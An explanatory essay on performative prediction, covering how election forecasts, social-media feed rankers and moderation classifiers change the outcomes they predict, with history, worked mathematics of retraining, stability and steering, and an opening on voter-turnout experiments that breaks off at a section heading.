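# Predictive models that change what they predict: election forecasts, social-media feeds and content moderation

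## How a prediction can change what it predicts

A prediction about people is performative when making it, or acting on it, changes what those people do. An election forecast, unlike a weather forecast, can affect what it predicts, because it reaches the voters whose choices it predicts and some of them may stay at home or switch sides because of it. Economists and sociologists worked on this problem for much of the twentieth century. It became a field of machine learning in 2020, when social-media platforms were already using predictive models to choose what people read and which of their posts stayed up.

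### Where predictions meet behaviour

On the morning of the US presidential election of November 8, 2016, the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton about a 71 percent chance of beating Donald Trump. A Clinton supporter who saw that number before voting and took it to mean that the race was over might have stayed at home. This would be an example of the complacency effect, in which people who think the result is already decided become less likely to vote. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues also describe a bandwagon effect, in which voters shift towards leading parties, and an underdog effect, in which they shift towards trailing ones. They note that researchers disagree about the strength of both. Since these effects can offset one another, a forecast could change many individual decisions and still leave the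 vote totals about the same.

The social network X, formerly Twitter, shows its users a "For You" page. This is an algorithmic feed, a stream of posts that a model chooses and orders, usually by predicted engagement. (A chronological feed just lists posts from followed accounts, newest first.) In the notes to the code that it released in May, X (2026) lists fifteen actions whose probability a model estimates for each reader and each post, among them a like, a reply, a repost, a block and a report. The program multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

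score = Σ (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

Likes and reposts carry positive weights, blocks and reports carry negative ones, and the posts with the highest scores go to the top. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the larger code release that followed in August, the model by then made about sixty predictions per post, and there were 35 places for a few thousand candidates. People can only like posts they see, so a high predicted probability of a like raises the actual probability by making the post more likely to be shown.

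A moderation classifier predicts whether a post breaks a rule, and its output triggers removal, demotion or review. In most categories of violation on Facebook and Instagram, software finds more than 90 percent of the content that Meta acts on before any user reports it, according to the company's *How technology detects violations* (2023). Much of that content is removed before anyone sees it. A dealer might advertise drugs in coded language, a problem that Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) mentions, and switch to another word after the classifier flags the advertisement and it is removed. The prediction then changes what the dealer writes next, but not whether the first post broke the rules.

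### Public and private, fulfilling and negating

In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani drew the basic distinction between private predictions, which have no causal power, and public predictions, which can alter the course of events (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction*, 2023). "Public" is slightly misleading, because it covers any prediction that the people concerned can see or that somebody acts on. A campaign's confidential estimate that a voter is wavering becomes public in this sense when a canvasser rings her doorbell because of it, even if she never learns of the estimate.

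The response function R gives the outcome R(p) that follows when someone publishes the prediction p. Suppose that a candidate would win 52 percent of the vote if nobody published a prediction, and that a pollster who knows this publishes 52. If a bandwagon effect adds two points, R(52) is 54. If her supporters become complacent and stay at home, R(52) might be 49, and she loses despite the prediction that she would win. Performativity is the causal effect of the prediction on the outcome, which is plus two points in the first case and minus three in the second.

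A self-fulfilling prediction pushes events towards the predicted result, and a self-negating one pushes them away from it. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's examples, people watch a recommended video because the platform displays it prominently, and a route fills with cars because a traffic service predicted that it would be empty. One forecast can have both effects, as in the bandwagon case above, where the predicted victory became safer but the predicted vote share became less accurate.

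Accuracy is therefore a poor test of whether a forecast influenced the result, because an accurate forecast may have helped to bring that result about. Perdomo (2025) points out in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that someone who looked only at the data could mistake a model that did this for a very good predictor that affects nothing.

In a feedback loop, the model's output changes behaviour, and the changed behaviour also becomes the model's next data. A single forecast on the eve of an election can be performative without creating a loop. But there is a loop if forecasters update their forecast daily using polls of people who have read the previous day's edition. Nearly all feeds and moderation systems also have feedback loops because of how companies train them.

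### How training closes the loop

Nobody gives these models an explicit theory of what people enjoy or which posts do harm. When Twitter published its recommendation code in March 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted that the code did not include the rule for ranking tweets. Models had learned the ranking from records of how users engaged with earlier tweets, and Twitter did not release the models or the records.

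Those records form a very long table. Each row holds a user, a post that appeared on her screen, and what she did with it, such as liking it, replying, watching for forty seconds or scrolling past. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its estimated probabilities fit the rows as closely as possible. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the underlying question is how people similar to this user treated posts similar to this one, and past behaviour is the main measure of similarity for both users and posts. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, and skips half of the videos, leaves records on more than half a million videos.

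Once the model is running, it determines which rows come next. A post that it ranks low collects few views and therefore few likes. A post at the top collects attention partly because it is at the top, and engineers have to work out how much of a click reflects the reader's taste and how much reflects her habit of starting there. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives the example of watch time on a video platform. The minutes that a visitor spends on a video depend in part on its quality and in part on the platform's own earlier prediction, since the platform gives better places to videos with high predicted watch time. Retraining fits the next model to that mixture. (Whether many rounds of this settle down is a mathematical question, and some of the answers are reassuring.)

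The people who make the posts also respond to the predictions. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely viewers were to click on them. Creators filled the platform with lurid thumbnails, so the company switched to predicting watch time.

In content moderation, human reviewers decide on posts and mark the policies they violate, and a classifier learns from these labels to find similar posts. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022) approvingly calls this a "human-technology feedback loop". But the software also sorts the reviewers' queue, putting severe and fast-spreading posts first, so it affects which posts it is trained on next. Meta has acknowledged that this selection matters, because under an older way of ordering the queue, many human decisions did little to improve the technology. If the classifier wrongly passes a post as harmless and no user reports it, the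 post may never be labeled. Unless the platform also sends reviewers a random sample of posts, the mistake will not show up in the training data.

Testing before launch does not remove the difficulty, because people wrote the test posts under the old system. According to Meta's 2026 account of its newer AI systems, the company compares their decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, deploys a system only once it has consistently beaten the existing methods, and watches for unexpected changes afterwards. These steps are sensible, and the monitoring is at least as important as the test because dealers' new code words will appear only after launch.

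### Three routes from prediction to behaviour

A forecast influences readers by changing what they believe. This can happen only if they see the number, roughly understand it and care about it, and the publisher has little control over what they do next. Researchers can study this effect without the publisher's permission by showing different forecasts to different people.

A prediction can also change an outcome through someone who acts on it, even if the person it concerns doesn't know about it. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe a bank whose model rates an applicant as a likely defaulter. The bank charges a higher interest rate, and the extra cost can cause the default. Their hospital examples show that the direction of the effect depends on the user's aim. A warning that a patient will probably be readmitted leads staff to follow up and prevent it.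 A prediction that a patient will probably die can lead doctors to withdraw treatment, and the patient dies. Election campaigns face a similar choice. Telephoning mainly the supporters whom the model expects to vote makes its scores more accurate, while telephoning those it expects to stay at home makes them less accurate. Removing a post is also an action based on a prediction, even when software does it.

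A feed can change what a reader does by using predicted scores to choose which 35 posts she sees. She sees no probability, and no official decides her case. How she would have responded to the other posts remains unknown. This route is the hardest to study from outside because the platform holds both the scores and the records.

Real systems combine these routes. Platforms feed estimates of whether a post is hate speech into the ranking model, and moderate by ranking likely hate speech lower in the feed. Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that X's August release included the filters for problematic content along with the ranking code. Users also write posts to suit the ranking as they understand it. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who follows each release of the code, reports that X now labels posts that push readers to reply, and may ignore predicted replies altogether when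 ranking them. Mick could not confirm that X had turned on this second change. If it has, X has changed its model in response to behaviour that the model encouraged.

### Ordinary drift and propaganda

Data about people also change for reasons unrelated to any model. A scandal breaks two weeks before the vote, or a World Cup begins and people start clicking on football. Fybish and Susnjak call such changes exogenous, and use the term "performative drift" only for changes that deploying a model causes. The two look alike to a company because both make its model fit worse. A before-and-after chart can't distinguish them, because that requires knowing whether the data would have changed in the same way under a different model or no model. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) therefore treats deploying a model as an intervention, like giving a drug in a clinical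 trial.

In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) say that the coupling between a model and the system it models inevitably causes drift. This is plausible for the government programmes they work on, where interventions based on the model change the households or patients it later scores. It seems too strong as a general claim, because rising prices change how people vote whether or not anyone publishes a forecast.

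Propagandists choose a message for the change it will produce. A faked poll meant to demoralise the other side, for example, is propaganda presented as a forecast. A prediction can be performative without any such intention, but what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering complicates the distinction. A model can reach a low error by learning what people are like or by steering them, which means changing them so that they are easier to predict, and no one can tell from the error alone which has happened. A company that tells its software only to raise a score could end up steering its users without anyone having decided to.

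Performativity also differs from Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops measuring well once people aim at it, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) warns against treating the two as the same. Goodhart's law fits people who write posts to attract replies, but not a voter who stays at home because her side looks likely to win, since she isn't aiming at any measure.

### From Morgenstern to machine learning

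In a 1928 thesis, Oskar Morgenstern, the economist who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome. He concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could not make forecasting possible, and he thought the same problem affected predictions about society in general.

The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the phenomenon its popular name in his 1948 essay "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy". His best-known example is a sound bank that fails because a rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money. In 1954 Herbert Simon studied bandwagon and underdog effects in election forecasts, having learned of the problem, by Perdomo's account, from Friedrich Hayek. Simon, like Grunberg and Modigliani in the same year, answered Morgenstern by proving that a forecaster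 can in principle allow for the public's reaction and still publish a correct forecast, provided that the outcome varies continuously with the prediction. They did not show how to find that forecast in practice.

The word "performativity" came to the subject from economic sociology. Michel Callon argued that economic theories help to make the markets they describe. Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo found an example in the Black–Scholes–Merton formula for pricing options, because traders' use of the formula brought prices closer to the ones it predicted. (This Merton is the sociologist's son.) MacKenzie later distinguished grades of the effect, which De Unánue and Sobrino summarise: people may merely use a model, the use may change their behaviour, or the world may come to look more like the model. A social-media feed could easily change its users' behaviour without making the world look more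 like its model.

Machine learning researchers still assumed that a model could not affect the source of its data. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt dropped that assumption in 2020. In their framework, a distribution map gives the data that would arise if each possible model were deployed. Morgenstern had worried about one central forecast affecting a whole economy, but a platform makes a separate prediction for every user and every post, so any effect on society is the sum of many small effects.

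### What the evidence has to answer

In any particular case, a prediction may have little or no effect on what it predicts. Establishing whether a feedback loop exists requires comparing what people did with what they would have done under a different prediction.

Hardt holds that in real settings a model's influence on its data is a large effect rather than a minor correction, though its strength and direction vary from case to case. Some caution is warranted for feeds. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's account of ranking, users engage with less than 1 percent of recommended posts on most platforms, and the power of these systems lies in their aggregate effect. In *Formalizing questions about feedback loops from model predictions*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica (2021) asked when it is worth estimating how people will react to a prediction and adjusting for it. The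 size of the reaction therefore matters to forecasters too, since the adjustment is presumably never worthwhile if the reaction is tiny.

Who controls the effect depends on the route. FiveThirtyEight could publish its 71 percent or withhold it, but could not choose how readers took it. X can change a weight overnight. By Mick's count the company moved the weight on a predicted "not interested" from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in December, a change that bears on the ranking of every post for every user of the feed. (Whether such control amounts to undue influence is a further question, and partly a moral one.)

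The last question is whether anyone can limit a prediction's effect on what it predicts. Limiting it is not always desirable because, as Perdomo stresses, influence is often the reason for predicting. A hospital, for example, predicts readmissions in order to prevent them. But voters who read a forecast have not asked to be influenced, and most users of a feed do not know what it predicts about them.

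## What the mathematics shows about predictions that cause their own outcomes

If a pollster knows exactly how voters would respond to any number she might publish, she can look for a forecast that will be correct after they respond to it. Such a forecast p satisfies p = R(p), where R(p) is the election result when she publishes p. The 1954 proof that such a forecast can exist takes only a few lines when the forecast is a single number.

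### The Grunberg–Modigliani–Simon theorem

Let R(p) be the result when forecast p is published, where both are vote shares between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, so that a slight change in the forecast never makes the result jump, then at least one forecast p satisfies p = R(p).

To prove this, let g(p) = R(p) − p, the amount by which the result exceeds the forecast. R(p) is a share of the vote, so it lies between 0 and 1. Therefore g(0) = R(0) is at least zero, and g(1) = R(1) − 1 is at most zero. A continuous function that starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero must equal zero somewhere. At that point R(p) = p, so the forecast matches the result.

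Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give Simon's version of the argument using a square, with the forecast along the bottom and the result up the side. The forecast and the result are equal along the square's diagonal. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch this diagonal.

If R jumps, there may be no such forecast. For example, if voters care only about who is ahead, a candidate might get 53 percent when the forecast puts her at 50 or below and 48 percent when it puts her above 50, so every forecast would be wrong. In a large electorate, though, different people presumably react to different leads, which would smooth out the jump. It therefore seems reasonable to assume that R is continuous for vote shares.

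### Complacent voters and bandwagons

Take an invented election in which a candidate's supporters become complacent:

R(p) = 0.52 − 0.5(p − 0.5)

Suppose a candidate gets 52 percent of the vote if the published forecast is a tie, and each extra point in her forecast lowers her share by half a point. If a pollster publishes 52 percent, she gets 51. The forecast that comes true satisfies p = 0.77 − 0.5p, where p is her forecast share, which gives p = 0.77/1.5, or about 51.33 percent. If voters who see no forecast assume that the race is even, she would get 52 percent with no forecast, so the correct private prediction is 52 percent and the correct public one is about 51.33 percent.

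The pollster could also find 51.33 without knowing the formula, if she could publish repeatedly and each time replace her forecast with the result it produced (in practice, with the next poll). Her forecasts would go 52, 51, 51.5, 51.25 and so on, halving the error each time. But suppose that each extra point in the forecast lowers the candidate's result by a point and a half. A forecast of 50.8 percent would come true, but the same procedure starting from 52 would move further from it each time, to 49, 53.5, 46.75 and then nearly 57. Trial and error can therefore fail to find the right forecast, even though the theorem guarantees that one exists.

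A bandwagon raises a more awkward problem. Let

R(p) = 0.5 + 0.1 tanh(20(p − 0.5))

where tanh is a function that climbs smoothly from −1 to 1. A candidate who is well ahead in the forecast gets close to 60 percent, and one who is well behind gets close to 40. Three forecasts come true, at about 40.4, 50 and 59.6 percent. A forecaster who publishes 59.6 is right, and a forecaster who publishes 40.4 would have been equally right, but a different candidate wins.

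The forecast of 50 percent is unstable. If the pollster starts at 51 and keeps publishing each new result as her next forecast, she gets 52.0, 53.8, 56.4 and 58.5, and ends up at 59.6. If she starts at 49, she ends up at 40.4. A forecaster who tries only to be accurate could therefore decide an even race through a small error in her first poll.

However, real voters would have to be very suggestible for an accurate forecaster to have a choice of winners. If a one-point rise in the forecast always adds less than a point to the result, then R(p) − p falls steadily as p rises and can equal zero only once, so at most one forecast can be accurate. In the example, adding a point to a forecast near 50 percent adds about two points to the vote.

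When several forecasts can come true, people may also fare much better under one than under another. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2025) models groups whose members can each give something up towards a common goal, such as containing a disease. If too few contribute, everyone risks a loss. Suppose that a group of ten needs five contributors, and that everyone believes a forecast naming the people who will contribute. A member then has reason to contribute only if exactly four others will. A forecast that names five people comes true, because each of the five is needed and nobody else is. But a forecast that nobody will contribute also comes true, and the group then fails to reach its goal.

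Suppose the forecaster first names four contributors, then updates each forecast to match what people did. Each of the other six people expects to be the missing fifth, so all six contribute, while the original four drop out because each expects only three others to contribute. The next forecast names the six. Everyone now expects at least five other contributors, so nobody contributes. The forecast after that names nobody and stays correct. Góis and colleagues prove that in a group where everyone's choice affects everyone else, updating for accuracy leads to failure with high probability. They make the strong assumptions that people are perfectly selfish and, for this result, trust the forecast completely. But the result shows that a forecaster can become perfectly accurate in a way that leaves everyone worse off.

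### From one forecast to a trained model

A curve on a square can't describe the response to a platform's many separate predictions. Perdomo and his three co-authors provided the necessary definitions in their 2020 framework.

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and let z stand for one row of data, such as a user, a post and what she did with it. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how wrong the model is on that row. The distribution map D gives the data D(θ) that arise when model θ is in use. The average loss of a model θ on data produced under a model φ, which may be a different one, is

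Risk(θ, D(φ)) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over rows z from D(φ)

What matters to a company after launch is how well a model does on the data that the model itself produces. This is the performative risk:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

A model θ is performatively stable if no other model has a lower risk on D(θ). It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. A company can check stability by retraining on data it already has and seeing whether it gets a better model, but it can't check optimality that way because it has never seen the data that the other models would have produced. In the special case of ordinary machine learning, D(θ) is the same for every θ, so stability and optimality are equivalent.

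The framework also includes a measure of how strongly people respond to the model. The distribution map has sensitivity ε if changing the parameters by a distance d moves the data by at most ε × d. The distance between two sets of data is the Wasserstein or "earth mover's" distance, which is the smallest average distance that the rows of one set must move to turn it into the other. A sensitivity of zero means that the model has no influence on the data.

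### What retraining does

Suppose that a platform wants to estimate what share of its readers will open a crime story. The true figure is 30 percent, in the sense that this is how many would open one if the platform did nothing to promote it. But the platform gives crime stories better places the higher its estimate, which adds half of the estimate to the share who open them:

share = 0.3 + 0.5 × estimate

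The platform starts with an estimate of 0 and observes a share of 0.3. It retrains by adopting the observed share as its new estimate, and then observes 0.45. The next estimates are 0.525 and 0.5625, and each round halves the remaining distance to 0.6. The process stops at 0.6, because the model predicts that 60 percent of readers will open a crime story and 60 percent do. The model fits its data perfectly, but the latest data don't show that half of this apparent interest comes from the platform's own promotion.

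The 2020 theorem gives general conditions for retraining to settle down. One is that the loss is strongly convex in the parameters with constant γ, so that its graph is bowl-shaped and curves upwards at least at a rate set by γ. Another is that the loss is smooth in the data with constant β, so that moving a row by one unit changes the slope of the bowl by at most β. If the sensitivity satisfies

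ε < γ/β

then retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ.

The proof compares two deployed models before and after one round of retraining. If they start a distance d apart, the data they produce differ by at most εd. Because the loss is smooth, this difference changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεd. The average loss also curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, so its lowest point, which is the retrained model, moves by at most βεd/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, the retrained models are therefore closer together than the deployed ones were, and repeated retraining brings all starting models towards the same model. With squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the ratio in the crime-story example equals the sensitivity, 0.5.

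If people respond more strongly than this, retraining can make the estimates grow without limit. Suppose the platform instead predicts minutes of watch time, and each predicted minute adds 1.5 minutes to the actual time. Starting from zero, the estimates go 0.3, 0.75, 1.425 and 2.44, and keep growing. Hardt proves that a penalty on large predictions can stop this. Adding δ × (prediction)² to the loss divides each new estimate by 1 + δ, so the estimates converge if the feedback, here 1.5, is smaller than 1 + δ. With δ = 1, they settle at 0.6 minutes.

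But the model this produces is permanently wrong. When the estimate is 0.6 minutes, viewers watch for 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 minutes, twice as long as predicted. Hardt's method does preserve the relative size of what he calls the stable signal, the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model. If one type of video has three times the intrinsic appeal of another, its estimate also ends up three times as large, provided the feedback is equally strong for both.

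When the strength of the feedback differs between stories, retraining can reverse their order. Suppose that without promotion, 40 percent of readers would open a science story and 30 percent would open a crime story. Suppose also that promotion adds 0.2 times the estimate for science and 0.5 times the estimate for crime. The stable estimates are then 0.4/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5 for science and 0.3/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6 for crime. A feed that ranked stories by these estimates would put crime first because readers of crime stories are easier to influence. Hardt's formulas cover this case, which seems to me the more realistic one for a social-media feed.

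Hardt shows that, under ideal conditions, a company can recover the strength of the feedback from just three consecutive models. In the crime-story example, the first three estimates are 0, 0.3 and 0.45. The second change is half as large as the first, so the feedback is 0.5. Subtracting its effect from the third estimate (0.45 − 0.5 × 0.3) gives the unpromoted share of 0.3. The calculation fails if readers' tastes or responsiveness change for other reasons between rounds, as they surely do on a news feed.

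### Learning and steering

The crime-story model is stable at 0.6, but it is not optimal. Each reader's outcome is 1 if she opens the story and 0 if she doesn't, and the platform scores its estimate by the average squared difference from these outcomes. The table gives this score for several estimates, each calculated on the data that estimate would produce.

| Estimate | Share of readers who open the story | Average squared error |
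|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 45% | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 60% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.20 |

Predicting that every reader will open the story gives the lowest error, even though only 80 percent do. Readers who split 80 to 20 are easier to predict than readers who split 60 to 40, and this reduces the error by more than the overestimate adds.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate these two effects by splitting up the performative risk. If φ is the model now in use and θ is a possible replacement, then

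PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

Risk(θ, D(φ)) measures how well the replacement fits people as they are now, and lowering it is learning. The amount in brackets is the change in error that comes from people's response to the replacement, and lowering it is steering. Moving the estimate from 0.6 to 1 makes the fit to current readers worse, raising the error from 0.24 to 0.40. The readers' response then lowers it by 0.20. The platform has gained accuracy by learning less and steering more. (Performative power, a measure of how far a firm can steer its users, grew out of this distinction.)

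The extreme case is an event that happens with exactly the probability that the forecaster announces, or P(y = 1) = p. Every forecast is then calibrated, which means that among the occasions with a forecast of 70 percent, the event happens 70 percent of the time, and likewise for every other number. The expected squared error is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

This error is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and zero at p = 0 and p = 1. So a forecaster can minimize it equally well by announcing a probability of 0 or 1. If a platform had this much influence over whether its users opened political videos, the most accurate model would cause each user to open them either always or never.

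Nobody has that much influence, so it's worth asking how much is enough. Suppose that the probability of the event is a + bp, where b is the part of the forecast that passes into the outcome. Some algebra gives an error of

(1 − 2b)p² + (b − 2a)p + a

If b is more than one half, this curve bends downwards, so its lowest point on the range from 0 to 1 is always at one end. If b is less than one half, the best forecast can lie in the middle, and then steering achieves little. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.2, the stable forecast is 37.5 percent and the optimal one is 33.3 percent, but the error falls only from 0.2344 to 0.2333. A forecaster who wants to minimise squared error therefore has a serious incentive to push people to extremes only when predictions are very influential. A platform that trains its models to raise total engagement has a different, more direct reason to steer people.

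The threshold of one half is an instance of a general result by Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. They prove that, under a further condition on how the data shift, the performative risk is bowl-shaped if ε is at most γ/(2β), half of the limit below which retraining converges. Between the two limits, retraining can converge to the worst possible model. In one version of their example, every data point equals 0.75θ and the loss is −θz + θ²/2. Each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 and so brings it closer to zero, while the performative risk is −0.25θ², which is highest at zero. (This loss is half the squared error minus half the square of the outcome, so a model does well under it by causing large outcomes as well as by being accurate.)

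The 2020 paper proved that stable and optimal models lie within a distance of 2Lε/γ of each other, where L limits how fast the loss can change as the data change. When a model's influence on the data (ε) is weak, retraining is therefore nearly as good as the best possible method. Miller and colleagues reply that L is often so large that the bound guarantees nothing useful. They compare a stable model to an echo chamber, in which people hear nothing that challenges what they already believe.

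To find the optimal model, a company has to learn how people respond to models other than its current one. Miller and colleagues propose deploying a series of randomly chosen models, estimating the response from the data, and then calculating which model would do best. In a simulation of loan applicants who adjust their finances to suit a bank's model, this method needed a few thousand samples. A more general search that ignored the structure of the response had not fully converged after a million samples.

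Retraining and experimentation therefore carry different risks. When the probability of the outcome always equals the forecast, P(y = 1) = p, every forecast is stable, so retraining leaves the forecast where it started. A company that tests several models on its users and keeps the one with the lowest error is comparing performative risks, so it may choose a model whose error is low because it steers users' behavior.

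### Calibrated forecasts that are of no use

Perdomo shows how to find calibrated forecasts without assuming that the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, provided that forecasts affect the outcome but not the other facts about a person. Continuity can fail when decisions involve a cutoff, as many do. In his example, school counsellors give extra attention to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a fixed level, so a tiny change in the forecast can cause a jump in the outcome.

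Perdomo adapts algorithms that computer scientists designed for forecasting against an opponent, who sees each forecast and then chooses the outcome to make the forecaster wrong. The public's reaction can't be worse than that. One of these algorithms, called K29, keeps a record of its past errors, counting an error as positive when the outcome was higher than the forecast. For each possible next forecast, it adds up the past errors in similar cases, giving more weight to those with similar forecasts. It then picks a forecast at which the positive and negative errors cancel out, or picks 0 or 1 if none exists. It works without a theory of how people respond. The remaining miscalibration shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of cases, so four times as many cases halve it. Perdomo shows that no method can improve on this rate in general.

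Forecasts can match results on average even when no single forecast comes true. The candidate in the earlier example gets 53 percent if the forecast is 50 or below and 48 percent if it is above 50. A forecaster who faced many such elections could publish 50.0 in two-fifths of them, chosen at random, and 50.1 in the rest. The average result would be 50 percent, almost exactly the average forecast. Each forecast would still be off by two or three points, and anyone who looked separately at the elections with a forecast of 50.0 would see that the candidate got 53 percent. Perdomo's guarantee in such cases covers only tests that treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike. It also concerns averages over many cases, which suits a platform or a school district better than a presidential election.

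Even so, calibration is a weak standard. Perdomo proves that for yes-or-no events, a forecaster who is calibrated across a rich enough set of tests is also performatively stable, so she can't find a better method from her data. But he also constructs a case in which such a forecaster does as badly as possible. The event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is at most 50 percent, and one point below it when the forecast is higher. Switching at random between 50 percent and slightly over 50 percent is calibrated on average, but its squared error is about 0.25, the same as for a coin toss, and it explains none of the variation in outcomes. Always forecasting 0, or always 1, has an error of 0.01.

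That doesn't make the extreme forecasts better in any sense people should care about. If the event is a student's graduation, forecasting 1 produces a school where nearly everyone graduates, forecasting 0 produces one where nearly everyone fails, and the two forecasts are equally accurate. Choosing between them requires a view of which outcome is desirable. Perdomo therefore suggests rethinking the goals of prediction and building them into the loss function. This is sensible for a school that openly tries to raise its graduation rate, but much harder to defend for an election forecaster.

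### Whether election forecasters should model their readers

In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg and colleagues advise pollsters against estimating R in order to publish the forecast that comes true. The mathematics seems to support doing so, and they grant that it might make the forecast more accurate, but they want election forecasts to stay simple enough for outsiders to audit and free from any attempt to manipulate voters.

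The invented elections above support both reasons. In the complacency example, the pollster's data point to 52 percent and she publishes 51.33. A critic could reproduce the 52 from the polls, but would have to either trust the adjustment or check a second model, of how voters respond to forecasts, which has far less evidence behind it. In the bandwagon example, a pollster who knows R knows that she can pick the winner, so she can no longer claim to be merely reporting, whatever she publishes.

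A simple forecast changes votes just as much as a sophisticated one with the same number in it, but its author hasn't calculated the effect. Góis and colleagues point out that if a forecaster publishes a snapshot of opinion before the forecast, readers may mistake the snapshot for a prediction of the result. I still find the advice persuasive for elections, because an honest error that anyone can trace is less dangerous than a correction that only the forecaster understands.

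A forecaster can also predict what will happen under each possible reaction and leave the reaction to the public. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives Covid-19 as an example. If the forecaster predicts many cases, people take precautions and cases stay low, while a prediction of few cases makes people careless and cases rise. But she can correctly predict many cases without precautions and few with them. People then take precautions and cases stay low, as she predicted.

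This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the reaction it specifies. An election forecaster could give one vote share for high turnout among a candidate's supporters and another for low turnout. That would remove the complacency effect from the forecast, but not a bandwagon effect, because the published numbers might also change whom people prefer. She would need a separate prediction for every combination of reactions. Góis and colleagues warn that such forecasts may become so complicated that people ignore them.

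### What the theory assumes

The basic framework assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data, regardless of which models came before, and it does not specify how long people take to respond. Drivers may adapt to a navigation service within hours, as Kehrenberg and colleagues observe, while loan applicants may take years. A company that retrains every day while its users adapt over months never observes the settled data that the basic theorem assumes. Researchers have extended the framework to gradual responses, and retraining still converges under similar conditions.

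The framework also lets people respond to a model's exact parameters, which almost no one outside the company knows. Users see recommendations, and voters see a number and perhaps a chart. Versions in which people respond only to the model's outputs are more realistic. They also relax the original theorem's requirement that the loss be strongly convex in the parameters, which generally does not hold for the neural networks behind modern feeds. The loss need only be convex in the outputs, a much easier condition to meet. For general non-convex losses, researchers have proved only that certain training methods reach a roughly stable model.

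Most of the theory also assumes a single forecaster. Real voters see several forecasts, and users move between platforms that all retrain on what those users do. In some models with competing predictors, retraining settles down, and in others it becomes chaotic.

The largest gap is in the evidence, as Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no data set that records a distribution map from real deployments. Collecting one would mean launching many different models and waiting for people to respond to each, which is expensive and sometimes unethical. Even then, the data would cover only the models tried. Researchers mostly take an ordinary data set, such as a file of loan applicants, and add an invented reaction. They can use these experiments to show that an algorithm copes with a given strength of response, but not to measure how strongly people actually respond.

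Records from a single deployed model do not show whether its predictions affected the outcomes either. If the model gives the same prediction to everyone with the same characteristics, the data contain no similar people with different predictions to compare. To measure the effect, researchers have to vary the predictions or find a situation in which they varied by accident.

The 2020 paper does not answer Jessica's question of when to adjust for people's reaction, and the complacency example shows why no theorem alone could. If each forecast point above 50 lowers the candidate's vote share by half a point, publishing 52 percent yields 51. If it lowers her share by a twentieth of a point, publishing 52 yields 51.9, which rounds to 52. The theorem holds in both cases, so only evidence about voters can show which is closer to a real election.

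## Experiments on whether election forecasts change turnout and votes

A forecast can lower turnout only if it changes something that people weigh when they decide whether to vote. In 1968 the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook wrote that decision as an inequality, now known as the calculus of voting. A person votes if

PB + D > C

P is the voter's estimate of the chance that her vote will decide the election. B is what she would gain if her candidate won, D is the satisfaction or sense of duty she gets from voting itself, and C is the time and trouble voting takes. A forecast mainly affects P, because a voter who expects a lopsided result will think her vote is less likely to decide it.

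P, the chance that one vote decides the election, is tiny in any large election, which gives some political scientists reason to doubt that forecasts matter. Fowler's doctoral thesis repeats Thomas Schwartz's joke comparing the effect of closeness on P to tall men's greater risk of bumping their heads on the moon. This argument is weaker if voters care about other people. A one-in-ten-million chance of deciding an election is worth almost nothing to a voter who considers only her own gain. If she thinks the better result is worth $10 to each of 330 million people, the same chance is worth $330, and a forecast that sharply reduced it would give her a reason to stay at home.

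Most forecasts should not sharply reduce the chance of a tie. If the forecaster's errors follow a bell curve of the same width in every race, a tie is only about 14 percent less likely when the favourite has a 71 percent chance of winning than when the race is even. An 87 percent chance halves the likelihood of a tie, and a 99 percent chance divides it by fifteen. Forecasts of Hillary Clinton's chance of winning in 2016 ranged from about 70 to 99 percent, so a voter who made this calculation would have reacted very differently to different websites. Hardly anyone makes it, so experiments are needed to find out how people interpret the forecasts.

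### How people read an 87 percent chance

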